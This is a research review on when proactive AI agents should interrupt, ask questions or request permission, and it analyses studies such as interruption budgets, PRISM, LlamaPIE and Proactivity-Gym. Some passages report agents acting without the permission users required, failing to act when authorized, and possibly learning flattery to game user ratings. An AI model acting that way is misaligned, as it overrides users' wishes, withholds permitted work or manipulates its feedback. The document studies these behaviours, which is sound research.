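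In the real meetings with 23 people, Jarvis at first waited for a pause and spoke. In the next part, it raised a virtual hand and spoke only after getting permission. Participants rated it 3.57 out of 5 for being unintrusive when it spoke directly and 4.70 when it raised its hand. They rated the appropriateness of its timing similarly in both parts. Ten people preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech, and eight said it depended.

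This suggests that the way an agent enters a conversation affects how intrusive it feels, even if people think its timing is no better. But all participants experienced direct speech first, so they may have got used to Jarvis by the time it raised its hand. They also gave both ratings from memory at the end of the session. The researchers acknowledge that the order prevents a controlled comparison.

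A member of the research team led every meeting and decided when to let Jarvis speak, so the 23 participants got the benefit of the raised hand without having to notice it and respond. In an ordinary meeting, one of them would have to do this, and might find it as distracting as a short spoken comment.

Waiting for permission also made some contributions pointless. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth lasted more than 50 seconds. Ten times during the study, somebody stated the right fact before Jarvis could.

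One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly. The researchers suggest a raised hand could help by letting the group decide whether a correction is worth making in public. But in this study, Jarvis showed its answer on the screen while its hand was up, so people could read the correction before anyone gave it permission to speak.

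## What an AI's questions cost the person who answers

People can answer Jarvis's raised hand with a yes or no, but AI agents also ask questions that take more thought. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the coding agent Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than users interrupt it.

An agent's clarifying question is an intervention even when the user requested the task, because the user did not request the question. Someone who tells an agent to exchange a pair of shoes and goes to make tea may come back to find that it has only asked for the size. But if the agent guesses the size, the user may have to exchange the shoes again.

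Researchers have often measured this burden by counting questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a count misses. Two agents handling an exchange each ask one question. The first asks the customer to confirm their only order, while the second proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve.

### A price for each question

Zhang and colleagues limit how many questions an agent may ask during a task, and call this limit an interruption budget. Once the agent reaches it, the software refuses to deliver further questions and tells the agent to carry on with what it knows. Each question that the agent does ask has a cost of

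1 + e + w,

where e is the effort of reading the question and w is how avoidable it was. A language model acts as the judge. It rates how easy the question is to read, r, from 0 to 20, and how valuable it is, v, from 0 to 10. Then e = 1 − r/20 and w = 1 − v/10, so every question costs between 1 and 3 units.

The judge gives a question a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. The judge doesn't see the user's reply or how the task turned out, so it doesn't penalize a sensible question for an unhelpful answer.

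Suppose an agent sends a slightly wordy request for an order number that it could have looked up. If r is 15 and v is 3, the question's burden is 1 + 0.25 + 0.7 = 1.95. A short question about which size the customer wants might have an r of 18 and a v of 9, which would make its burden 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.20. By this measure, five questions of the first kind are about as burdensome as eight of the second.

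Horvitz's rule keeps the benefit of an intervention separate from its burden, but this formula makes the burden depend partly on the benefit. A pointless question therefore counts against an agent twice, since it doesn't help with the task and is also scored as more burdensome. Counting it twice makes sense only if people do find pointless questions more burdensome.

### Which conversations seemed more tiring

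To check this, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions, but their costs differed by at least 0.5 units. The annotators said which conversation seemed more tiring overall, or that the two seemed equally tiring. When they chose one, it was the higher-cost conversation 75 percent of the time.

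Nearly all of this agreement came from the value of the questions. Value alone predicted 73.6 percent of the annotators' choices. Reading effort alone predicted 57.3 percent, and the number of words in the questions predicted 56.7 percent, neither clearly better than chance. However, the researchers had paired conversations of similar length, and the typical difference in reading effort within a pair was only 0.10 units, compared with 0.70 for avoidability. The study is fairly good evidence that pointless questions seem tiring, but it could easily have missed an effect of long or confusing ones.

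In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions. The annotators rated its questions as more burdensome in 90.8 percent of their answers, but rated the whole conversation as more tiring in only 62.5 percent.

The annotators read transcripts with simulated customers, so nobody in the study was interrupted. A reader can see that a question is pointless, but may not appreciate how annoying it is to get up and look for a receipt. The study compares one outsider's estimate with another's, so it can't show whether either overestimates or underestimates the burden on the people who have to answer.

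The researchers gave e and w equal weight before collecting any judgments, which kept them from adjusting the formula to fit the annotators' answers. But those answers can't show that the weights are right. Under the formula, one worthless question that is perfectly easy to read is as bad as two perfect questions. The annotators said only which conversation was worse, so the true ratio could be quite different.

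### What a limit saves

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and on buying products from an online store. Another model played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task and earned a reward of 49.4 out of 100. When they could ask nothing, they earned 35.4. These are the results with a limit:

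| Most questions allowed | Cost saved | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |

Measuring limits on questions by the share of total reward agents still earn makes the limits look better than they are, because the agents could earn most of that reward without asking anything. When limited to one question, they lose about half the benefit of asking.

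Compared with no limit, a limit of three reduces cost by about 1.6 units and reward by 2.8 points, or about 1.8 points per unit. The limit is worthwhile for a customer who would give up more than that to avoid one unit of cost. The researchers use 3 points per unit as an illustration, but they chose that figure after the evaluation and did not ask any customers, so the comparison between a needless question and a worse result is still a guess.

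The savings also exclude questions the company's rules require, such as a request for proof of identity. Looking up an account number probably isn't much easier for customers when a policy requires it. The agents asked more of these required questions than of the optional ones, about 3.4 per task when they had no limit. If each required question counts as one unit, the three limits save 38, 27 and 17 percent.

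Telling the models to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced the cost by only 16 percent. In the online store, agents that were allowed three questions incurred 10 percent more cost than agents with no limit. The limit itself can't cause extra questions, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the instructions that mention it. Some models may have taken the limit as encouragement to ask.

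### Better questions

Models differed greatly in how much they gained from asking questions. Without a limit, GPT-6-Astra gained 7.8 points of reward per unit of cost and Grok-4.6 gained 7.3, while the other six gained at most 3.3. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7.

A single limit on questions for all models is crude. If a unit of cost counts as much as 3 points of reward, the three most efficient models do best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five do best with a limit of one.

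Zhang and colleagues also had each model review its own questions before sending them, and approve, rewrite or drop each one. The model's memory stored all the user's replies word for word, along with a summary of the task so far. At the same limits, this review reduced the cost by another 13 percent and the reward by 0.8 points. The models asked 20 percent fewer of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below for value, but only 5 percent fewer of those it rated 8 or above.

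The memory was essential. Without it, reviewing questions slightly lowered the reward agents earned for the same cost. GPT-6-Astra, for instance, often asked telecom customers for a phone number they had already given. With the memory, the rate of repeated questions about the phone line fell from 36 percent to 1 percent.

In the online store, asking too little was the bigger problem. Even with no limit and no review, agents discovered only 31 percent of what the shoppers wanted but had not mentioned. The review also dropped too many questions. When a page listed the available waist sizes, for example, the model could treat the question of which size the shopper wanted as already answered. Requiring a specific reason for dropping a question raised the reward by 5.2 points in a test with three models.

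These results depend on how the simulated customers behave. With a limit of one question, the review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what they were asked about. When customers followed the tests' original instructions, the review lowered the reward by 2.5 points. Real customers also vary, and some explain everything in their first message.

### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

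*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an agent to decide whether to ask a question. The agent lists the things the user might want, with a probability for each, and works out the expected value of the best action it could take now. It then works out how well it could do after each possible answer to the question. The average improvement is the value of the information, and the agent asks only if this value exceeds a fixed cost per question, c.

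Suppose an agent is buying a T-shirt and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants a medium and a 40 percent chance that they want a large. The right size is worth 1 and the wrong size is worth 0. Buying a medium now has an expected value of 0.6. Asking the user would reveal the right size and raise the expected value to 1, so the answer is worth 0.4. If the agent were already 95 percent sure, the answer would be worth only 0.05.

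Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, so settling the last 5 percent of doubt would be worth 0.5. The same question may therefore be worth asking about an illness but not about a T-shirt. An agent that stops asking once it is 95 percent sure would treat the two cases alike.

Dong and colleagues' method did at least as well as hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but it was less successful when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses, the method scored −0.96 with a penalty of 0.20 per question, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. So an agent can know the penalty for a question and still ask too many, perhaps because it overestimates what it will learn.

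The researchers set the cost of a question, c, themselves, at values from 0.01 to 0.20, and gave every question the same cost. They acknowledge this is a simplification and suggest refining it through user research. Their method can determine whether to ask a question that costs 0.05, but not whether a particular question costs that much. Zhang and colleagues let the cost vary between questions, but use it to score agents afterward, not to help them decide what to ask.

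Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the value-of-information method, and it did poorly. Without a limit, it raised the cost by 4 percent. In a test on three models with the same limits as ordinary agents, the judge rated its questions 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale. But their version estimated how much a question would reduce uncertainty about what the user wanted, not how much it would improve the result, so it could favor a question about the color of the box over one about the size of the shoes. Dong and colleagues designed the original method to avoid that mistake, so this was not a fair test of it.

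### Questions that people like

People sometimes prefer an assistant that asks questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got it immediately. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better.

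Some of that satisfaction may have come from the recommendations, which reflected people's answers. The questions were also unusually good, because the researchers generated 54 and kept the 18 they rated best at bringing out preferences that mattered. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, such questions would have a w close to zero. The experiment shows that people can be happier after answering a few good questions, but not that they would welcome needless ones.

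The questions had a drawback that satisfaction ratings wouldn't measure. People who had answered them spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept a mistake about something the questions had covered. Someone who ends up with the wrong apartment is worse off because of this, but that harm isn't part of how burdensome the questions felt.

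### Permission requests

Coding agents often ask for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes.

The approval rate alone can't show that people are tired of the requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so a developer who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Hospital override rates are hard to interpret for much the same reason.

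In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This decline is consistent with fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue from the session also can't explain most of the mistakes, since about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving requests from their own work, or cared less because the project wasn't theirs.

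Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. Auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps.

The steps people take to avoid permission requests may be better evidence of how burdensome the requests are. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of these users may just want the agent to keep working while they are away.

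Studies based on users' own accounts suggest that permission requests annoy people. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports about agents that work with files. Some users allowed every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

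Short requests can also be hard to judge. The same paper gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It takes a second to read, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. A developer who wants to answer responsibly has to open the file first.

Some agents use past approvals to learn when to stop asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. An agent that made this mistake could take a tired user's clicks as permission to do more.

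Needless requests can also make later ones less useful. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If a user catches 17 percent of dangerous commands, about one permission request in 5,900 prevents harm. If the user's attention drops and they catch only 5 percent, one in 20,000 does. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both ignore this decline in attention, because they give an agent's fiftieth question the same penalty as an identical first one. Zhang and colleagues also don't penalize confirmations that a company's rules require, so an agent could ask for hundreds of them without penalty.

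## Training models to estimate the felt cost

Zhang et al. and Dong et al. themselves chose how much to penalize an agent for asking a question. A model might instead learn from people how bad an intervention will feel. Several teams have trained models to decide when to offer unrequested help, but these models mostly learned to predict whether the help was wanted, not how much it would bother someone.

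### Learning what people would accept

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, trained an agent that follows events on someone's computer, such as a new email or a switch between programs, and either proposes a task or stays silent. They recorded real activity, including typing, mouse movements and web pages, and used a language model to turn the records into plain descriptions. They kept 233 real events for testing. For training, they created another 6,790, using GPT-4o to generate the scenarios, simulate the user and describe what happened next.

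To find out which proposals people would accept, the researchers had nine language models suggest tasks for each event and kept five of the suggestions. Three annotators marked each one "accept", "reject" or, if nothing in the events called for help, "reject all", and the researchers used the majority label. The annotators read about the offers instead of receiving them during their own work, so their labels are observers' guesses, much like those of the people who watched the Pittsburgh videos.

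Lu and colleagues used 1,640 of these labels to train a reward model, which scores an agent's proposals in place of a person. On the remaining 120, it agreed with the annotators' majority 91.7 percent of the time. Without this training, GPT-4o agreed only 50.8 percent of the time, because it accepted almost every proposal, including all those the annotators thought the user didn't need.

The reward model correctly rejected all of those unneeded offers, but there were only 30 of them, judging by the percentages. A model that got one in ten wrong would still have about a 4 percent chance of a perfect score. The researchers also split the labels at random, so suggestions about the same event may be in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

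The agents themselves improved much less. The reward model rejected 56 percent of offers from one agent, based on Qwen2-7B, before training and 50 percent after.

Letting an agent make up to three suggestions at once seemed to help more, cutting GPT-4o's share of rejected offers from 52 to 36 percent. But the scoring counted a set as accepted if the reward model accepted any suggestion in it, while a real user would have had to read them all. The measured rate of false alarms could therefore fall even as the burden on users rose.

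### Calibrated probabilities, assumed costs

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, went further by building the cost of an unwanted offer into the decision. Their system estimates two probabilities: n, that the person needs help, and a, that they would accept an offer of it. Let F be the cost of an offer that the person rejects, and M the cost of staying silent when they needed help and would have accepted it. The expected cost of speaking is (1 − a)F, and the expected cost of silence is a × n × M. The system should therefore speak when

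a ≥ F/(F + nM).

If the person certainly needs help, n is 1 and the rule is the same as Horvitz's. When need is less certain, the system has to be more confident that the person will accept help. With F at 1 and M at 2, the threshold for a is 0.36 if n is 0.9, and 0.71 if n is 0.2. If the estimate of a is within 0.1 of the threshold, the system reconsiders with a slower round of reasoning, which happened in about 11 percent of cases.

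Fu and colleagues chose the values of F and M themselves, trying ratios from 1:4 to 1.2:1. They did not ask users how burdensome an unwanted offer was, so PRISM calibrates the probabilities but relies on an assumed burden.

If developers set F too low for a user, they won't find the mistake by improving the estimates of n and a, just as they can't find it by counting dismissals under Horvitz's rule.

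Changing the ratio from 1:4 to 1.2:1 reduced the share of offers that were false alarms from 29.6 to 23.2 percent. It also reduced recall, the share of chances to help that the system caught, from 100 to 89.6 percent. Developers can adjust the ratio without retraining the model, but they still need to know which setting suits their users.

PRISM's probabilities also needed correcting, so Fu and colleagues used temperature scaling, which applies a single adjustment to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 13.2 to 7.4 percentage points for acceptance, and from 21.5 to 12.2 for need. In a test of an untrained and uncalibrated model, a threshold that varied with need did worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5.

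The "actual" rates came mainly from three language models, which voted on whether each offer was needed and likely to be accepted. As a check, seven volunteers labeled 229 events, and their majority label matched the models' 89.1 percent of the time. One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1, also made the decisions PRISM was trained to copy, which could have favored PRISM. However, PRISM also did better than DeepSeek-R1 when people did the judging. False alarms made up 25.9 percent of PRISM's offers, compared with 29.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's.

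Fu and colleagues report a much larger improvement over Lu and colleagues' best agent, from 50.2 to 22.9 percent. But the two percentages are probably not directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues' figures for the older agents match Lu and colleagues' to the hundredth of a point, and Lu and colleagues used a different judge.

An appendix also contradicts the paper's main formula. It gives the threshold as nM/(F + nM), which would make the system speak less readily the more the person needed help. When the researchers raised the relative cost of false alarms, PRISM spoke less, as the main formula predicts, so the appendix formula probably did not produce those results. Anyone who reuses the code would do well to check which formula it runs.

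### Small models that decide when to speak

An assistant may not need a language model to decide when to help. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a graph that connects each event on a computer to the files, programs and web pages involved. Given one event that required help and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for the best language model they tested. The small model took about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop, so it could run constantly on either.

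Adding the graph model to 14 language models raised their scores on Lu and colleagues' test by an average of 16.7 points out of 100. Little of this gain seems to have come from better timing. When the researchers had the assistant make a suggestion at every event and changed nothing else, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the files and pages the graph model had selected with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points.

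The small model was trained on Lu and colleagues' data, so it also predicts whether help is called for rather than how much a suggestion would bother someone. Its probabilities were off by about 33 percentage points on average and would need correcting before anyone could use them in a rule like Horvitz's or PRISM's.

In *LlamaPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) did ask users about disruption. Their assistant listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words to the wearer through a headset, such as a forgotten name. A small model decides when the wearer needs help. A larger model then either writes the whisper or overrides that decision and stays silent. The researchers trained both models on dialogues written by Anthropic's Claude, which they had instructed to follow principles such as being unobtrusive.

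LlamaPIE spoke much less often when more of its larger model's training examples were examples of silence. With no such examples, the larger model spoke all 180 times that the small model called on it. With 25 percent, it spoke 101 times out of 222, and with 50 percent, 28 times out of 283. The researchers chose 25 percent because GPT-4o rated the resulting whispers as the most useful.

Fifteen people then read about a topic for a few minutes and answered questions about it in conversation:

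| | No assistant | ChatGPT on request | LlamaPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Average delay before answering | 3.3 seconds | 13.4 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Disruption, from 1 to 5 | Not rated | 4.73 | 2.4 |

In this study, unasked help was much less disruptive than help people had to request, because typing a question to ChatGPT interrupts a conversation far more than hearing a two-word whisper. Participants probably also minded the whispers less because they were facing a quiz and wanted the answers. Someone chatting with a friend might find the same whisper more annoying.

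### How far an agent should go

An agent also has to decide whether to prepare something quietly, suggest it or do it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which tests this decision in ten simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days each. The simulated users differ in how much they want to approve beforehand. The best model, Claude Opus 5, acted at the level of initiative the user wanted in 52.4 percent of tasks.

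The agents often did too little. When the user had already authorized them to act, the agents made no valid attempt to do so in 77 percent of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made no valid attempt in 46 percent. The agents may have overestimated how unwelcome the action would be, or they may have been bad at carrying it out.

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people, mostly students, to read records of an agent's behavior and imagine being its user. In one record, the user had told the agent to ask before adding study sessions to a calendar. It did so on day 2, but on day 4 it added a session without asking. The session was sensible and didn't clash with anything.

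Participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes then ignored them, and rose by 1.27 when an agent switched from ignoring them to respecting them. In a case where the agent respected the user's wishes, ignored them once and then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness.

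The burden of an intervention may depend on what the agent has done before. A calendar entry from an agent that has already ignored an instruction might be more irritating than the same entry from one that hasn't. A model given only the latest message would not account for this.

Participants also compared an agent that followed the user's wishes about approval but left out a detail with one that got every detail right but ignored those wishes. They chose the first in 68.3 percent of comparisons when the user had asked to approve actions beforehand, but in only 15.0 percent when the user had told the agent to go ahead. In both cases they usually chose the agent that asked first, so they seem to have minded an unauthorized action more than a needless request for approval.

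The participants were good at applying someone else's stated preference. When the two agents' work was equally good, participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes 85.7 percent of the time if they shared the user's preference and 90.6 percent if they didn't. This is encouraging for agents with written instructions, but the maker of the unfinished poster had not told Team Agent to leave it alone.

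### Language models in place of users

Asking people to rate every message is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. In Proactivity-Gym, two models rated how much users would trust each agent. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the agent did its tasks, but only at 0.23 with how often it acted at the level the user wanted, which mattered a lot to the human participants. People and models rated different records, so we can't calculate how far the models overestimated trust.

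*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of AI replies with language models' ratings. GPT-5 wrote replies in 90 situations involving private information, such as answering an email on someone's behalf. Ninety-four people rated the replies for helpfulness and respect for privacy, with at least five people rating each one. Five language models answered the same questions.

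The models' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's average ratings, at 0.24 to 0.68 depending on the model and the question. The models agreed with one another much more than people did, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of the mismatch comes from noise in the averages, which are based on only five people's opinions. If the reliability of one person's rating is roughly 0.36, a perfect predictor of average opinion would correlate at about 0.86 with these averages. The models fell well short of that, so they probably made mistakes of their own. In one situation, all five participants noticed sensitive credit card details, but one model stated that there was no explicitly sensitive financial information.

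In this study, agreement among the five models mostly showed that they were similar, though a developer might reasonably have taken it as a sign that they were right. The participants disagreed about questions such as whether an email could include a temporary password, and a single score can't represent both sides.

Wu and colleagues did not ask about intrusiveness, and the judges might do better or worse at estimating it. The LlamaPIE study gives a small hint that they might be too optimistic. GPT-4o rated the assistant about 4.8 out of 5 for being unobtrusive, while users rated its disruptiveness 2.4 out of 5, or 3.6 with the scale reversed. But the conversations and questions were different, so the gap does not measure GPT-4o's error. The researchers found that GPT-4o's ratings of usefulness agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other, but they did not check its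 ratings of unobtrusiveness in this way.

### Accepting help without being glad of it

Acceptance, like clicks on notifications, is a poor measure of burden, even when it comes from the actual user. People may accept an offer just to get back to work, or decline one that didn't bother them.

Suppose 60 percent of people accept each of two messages, and everyone rates how bad each message felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone rates the first message 1. Those who accept the second message rate it 1, and those who refuse it rate it 6. The average rating is 1 for the first message and 3 for the second, but a model trained only on acceptance would treat them as equally good.

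Fu and colleagues found a related problem when they had PRISM ignore need and consider only the probability of acceptance. False alarms rose from 22.9 to 62.5 percent of its offers. They attribute this to users often accepting helpful suggestions that come at a bad time. This is plausible, but the test relied on language models' verdicts instead of users' reactions, so it doesn't show how often real people do this.

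An alternative is to train a model on people's ratings of how bad each intervention felt, and have it predict the rating before acting. None of these recent systems does that. LlamaPIE's users rated disruption only after the conversation, and they rated the assistant as a whole rather than each intervention. BusyBody, two decades earlier, came closer in one respect because it learned from what people reported while they worked, but they reported only whether they were busy.

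### Ratings for interventions that never happened

People can rate only the interventions they receive. If an agent avoids interrupting at moments it expects to be bad, it will collect few ratings from those moments, and the ratings it does collect will make interruptions look better than they are.

Suppose an agent could have interrupted someone at 100 breaks between tasks and at 100 moments during a task. It interrupted at 80 of the breaks and 20 of the moments during a task. The person rated each interruption at a break 2 out of 7 for badness and each one during a task 5. The average rating was 2.6, but it would have been 3.5 if the agent had interrupted every time.

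PRISM's training includes a standard correction for this problem, called inverse propensity scoring. It weights each observation by one divided by the chance that the agent would intervene. In this example, ratings from breaks get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the others get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted average is

(80 × 1.25 × 2 + 20 × 5 × 5)/(80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 3.5,

which is right. But the method works only if the agent sometimes intervenes in every kind of situation and the developer knows how likely it was to do so. If it never interrupts phone calls, there are no ratings from phone calls to weight.

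Occasional random interventions, like the prompts in HeartSteps, would provide the missing ratings. Using them would also mean knowingly bothering people at moments that are probably bad. That may be acceptable for a small notice on a screen, but not for reading out a private message in a meeting.

### Learning what one person minds

A model that predicts the average rating will be wrong for anyone whose ratings differ from the average. Training a separate model for each user avoids this but requires many ratings from each user, which new users haven't given yet.

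A common compromise is to start from the group's average and move toward the individual's as ratings come in. If g is the group's average and r is the average of the n ratings one person has given, the estimate for that person is

(k × g + n × r)/(k + n),

where k sets how many ratings it takes before the person's own average counts as much as the group's. Suppose the group rates reminders 3 for badness, k is 5, and one user keeps rating them 5. The estimate for that user is 4 after five ratings and 4.6 after twenty. If people differ greatly, as Wu and colleagues' participants did, k should be small.

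Asking for twenty ratings is a burden, and the people who most dislike interruptions may be the least willing to answer. An agent can ask less often by asking only when the answer could change what it does. If a reminder would be worth sending at any burden below 6, the agent has little reason to ask whether it feels like a 2 or a 3. Users can also state a preference, as they did in Proactivity-Gym. One clear instruction not to act without permission is probably more useful than a dozen ratings.

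### Rewarding silence and flattery

If developers reward a model only for keeping burden low, its best policy is never to speak. Even a less extreme reward can push a model that way. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, agents drafted a proposal, learned whether the reward model accepted it, and could then revise it. GPT-4o's recall fell from 98 to 57 percent, while the share of its offers that the reward model rejected fell only from 52 to 45 percent. The researchers observed that agents went silent after the feedback. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, which had been making even more unwanted offers, improved on the researchers' combined score when given feedback.

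Rewarding a model too much for speaking causes the opposite problem. *ProactiveBench* (2026) describes training image-interpreting models to choose between answering and making a "proactive suggestion". As the reward for suggestions rose, one small model's suggestion rate went from 0.4 to 15.1. When a suggestion earned as much as a correct answer, the model made far too many and rarely answered correctly. Giving suggestions a smaller reward than correct answers generally worked better, but the researchers still had to choose how much smaller.

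A model that writes its own messages could also learn to improve its ratings through flattery. If people are less annoyed by a needless comment that begins by praising their work, training on their ratings will encourage praise. A polite interruption may really be less burdensome than a rude one, but praise makes the message take longer to read, and people may tire of compliments that always come before a request.

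Developers can reduce needless silence by estimating each message's burden and benefit separately and rewarding benefit minus burden. Flattery is harder to prevent because it changes the ratings users give. It might help to use separate models to predict burden and to write messages, and to train the predictor partly on plainly worded messages.

### Letting the agent wait

An agent that can only speak or stay silent will sometimes have to choose between interrupting at a bad moment and not helping. The models in PITCH were not told that saying no would give them another chance. An explicit option to wait would let an agent save a useful message for later or do the work in the background.

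Oh and colleagues' participants strongly preferred to get help later rather than during their current task. They accepted correct help that competed with that task for time or computing power in only 26.7 percent of their answers. They accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8 percent, even though they would have to correct it in the morning. When immediate help would take just ten minutes to review and endanger no deadline, 64.4 percent still preferred to get it later. One participant who disagreed pointed out that users can't correct an agent that makes a mistake while they are asleep.

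Current agents rarely use the option to wait well. Each scenario in Proactivity-Gym included an urgent task and one that could wait, which competed for the same time or resources. On average, agents prioritized the urgent task in 44 percent of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11 percent. Agents got no credit for postponing the second task without saying so, so the 11 percent may leave out some that waited silently. Claude Opus 5 did both correctly in 62 percent of runs with the agent software OpenClaw and in 41 percent with Claude Code, so an agent's ability to wait seems to depend on the software around the model as well as the model.

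## How an estimate of felt cost could be tested

An agent can wait for a better moment only if it can tell good moments from bad ones. An argues that developers can't properly train it to do so because they have no agreed way to measure success. A health app can check its prompts against a validated outcome, such as how many steps people take soon afterward, but a general-purpose assistant has no such outcome for developers to use as a shared training reward.

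Step counts don't measure how much a prompt bothered anyone, but An's proposed benchmark includes an explicit cost for interrupting people. An computed the benchmark's metrics automatically on 131.5 hours of seeded labels, and they distinguished the reference policies from one another. A benchmark must do this, but only ratings from recipients can show whether its cost term is right.

Other designs leave the cost unspecified or have a language model judge it. *Time and Space* (2026) describes a memory system for personal agents that sends a reminder only if a deadline is near, the task is unfinished, and acting is worth more than the cost of interrupting. Whoever builds the agent has to supply both the value and the cost. *ProACT* (2026) presents an agent for group conversations and uses a language model to label each of the agent's outputs as "non-interruptive" or not.

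### A proposed test

The test proposed below combines published methods, mainly the random prompts of HeartSteps and the questions BusyBody asked people at work.

1. Whenever the assistant has a message to send, it records how bad it expects the message to feel, from 1 to 7. The recipient doesn't see this estimate.
2. A random draw decides whether the message goes out.
3. A few minutes after a message, the recipient rates how bad it felt on the same scale.
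4. The researchers compare estimates with ratings, separately for each person and each kind of message.

The assistant has to record its estimate before it sees the recipient's reaction, so that it can't adjust the number afterward. If the moments for intervening are chosen at random, the recipient also rates some interventions that the assistant would otherwise not have made.

The draw also allows a second check. Researchers could sometimes ask people how irritated they have felt over the last ten minutes, whether or not a message went out. If the average answer is 3.4 after a message and 2.6 after a withheld one, the messages added about 0.8 points of irritation. The rest came from other things, such as the job, the weather or the questions themselves.

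The chance of being sent can differ between messages, because researchers can correct for the differences with inverse propensity scoring. For example, an assistant might send half of the messages it expects to feel mildly intrusive and a tenth of those it expects to feel very intrusive. Researchers should withhold messages that could do real harm and always send urgent warnings, which means the test can't show how well the assistant estimates the burden of either kind.

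An always-on sensor has no single moment to randomize. Researchers would have to randomly assign it to be on or off for a whole day or week, and the person would give a rating each evening. In a group chat, everyone who saw the message should rate it, including people it wasn't meant for.

Collecting enough ratings is manageable for a group but harder for one person. If the gap between estimate and rating typically varies by about 1.5 points from one message to the next, it takes around 70 ratings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average error of half a point. One person giving three ratings a day would need more than three weeks to provide them.

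It is tempting to save time by averaging over people or over kinds of message, but this can hide large errors. Suppose a model gives every message an estimate of 3:

| | Estimate | Nadia's rating | Omar's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Corrections | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Nadia's and Omar's ratings both average 3, as do the ratings for reminders and corrections. Every estimate the model makes is off by 2, but it seems accurate when its estimates are averaged by person or by kind of message.

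### Order and level

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good match. Suppose a recipient rates three messages 4, 5 and 6, and three models estimate those ratings in advance:

| Estimates | Average signed error | Average size of error | Order of the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −3 | 3 | Correct |
| 6, 5, 4 | 0 | 1.33 | Reversed |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.67 | None |

If a message is worth sending only when its burden is below 4.5, the assistant should send only the first one. The first model would send all three. The second would send only the third, the most burdensome. The last model would send nothing, although it has the smallest errors and is perfectly calibrated, since the messages it estimates at 5 receive an average rating of 5.

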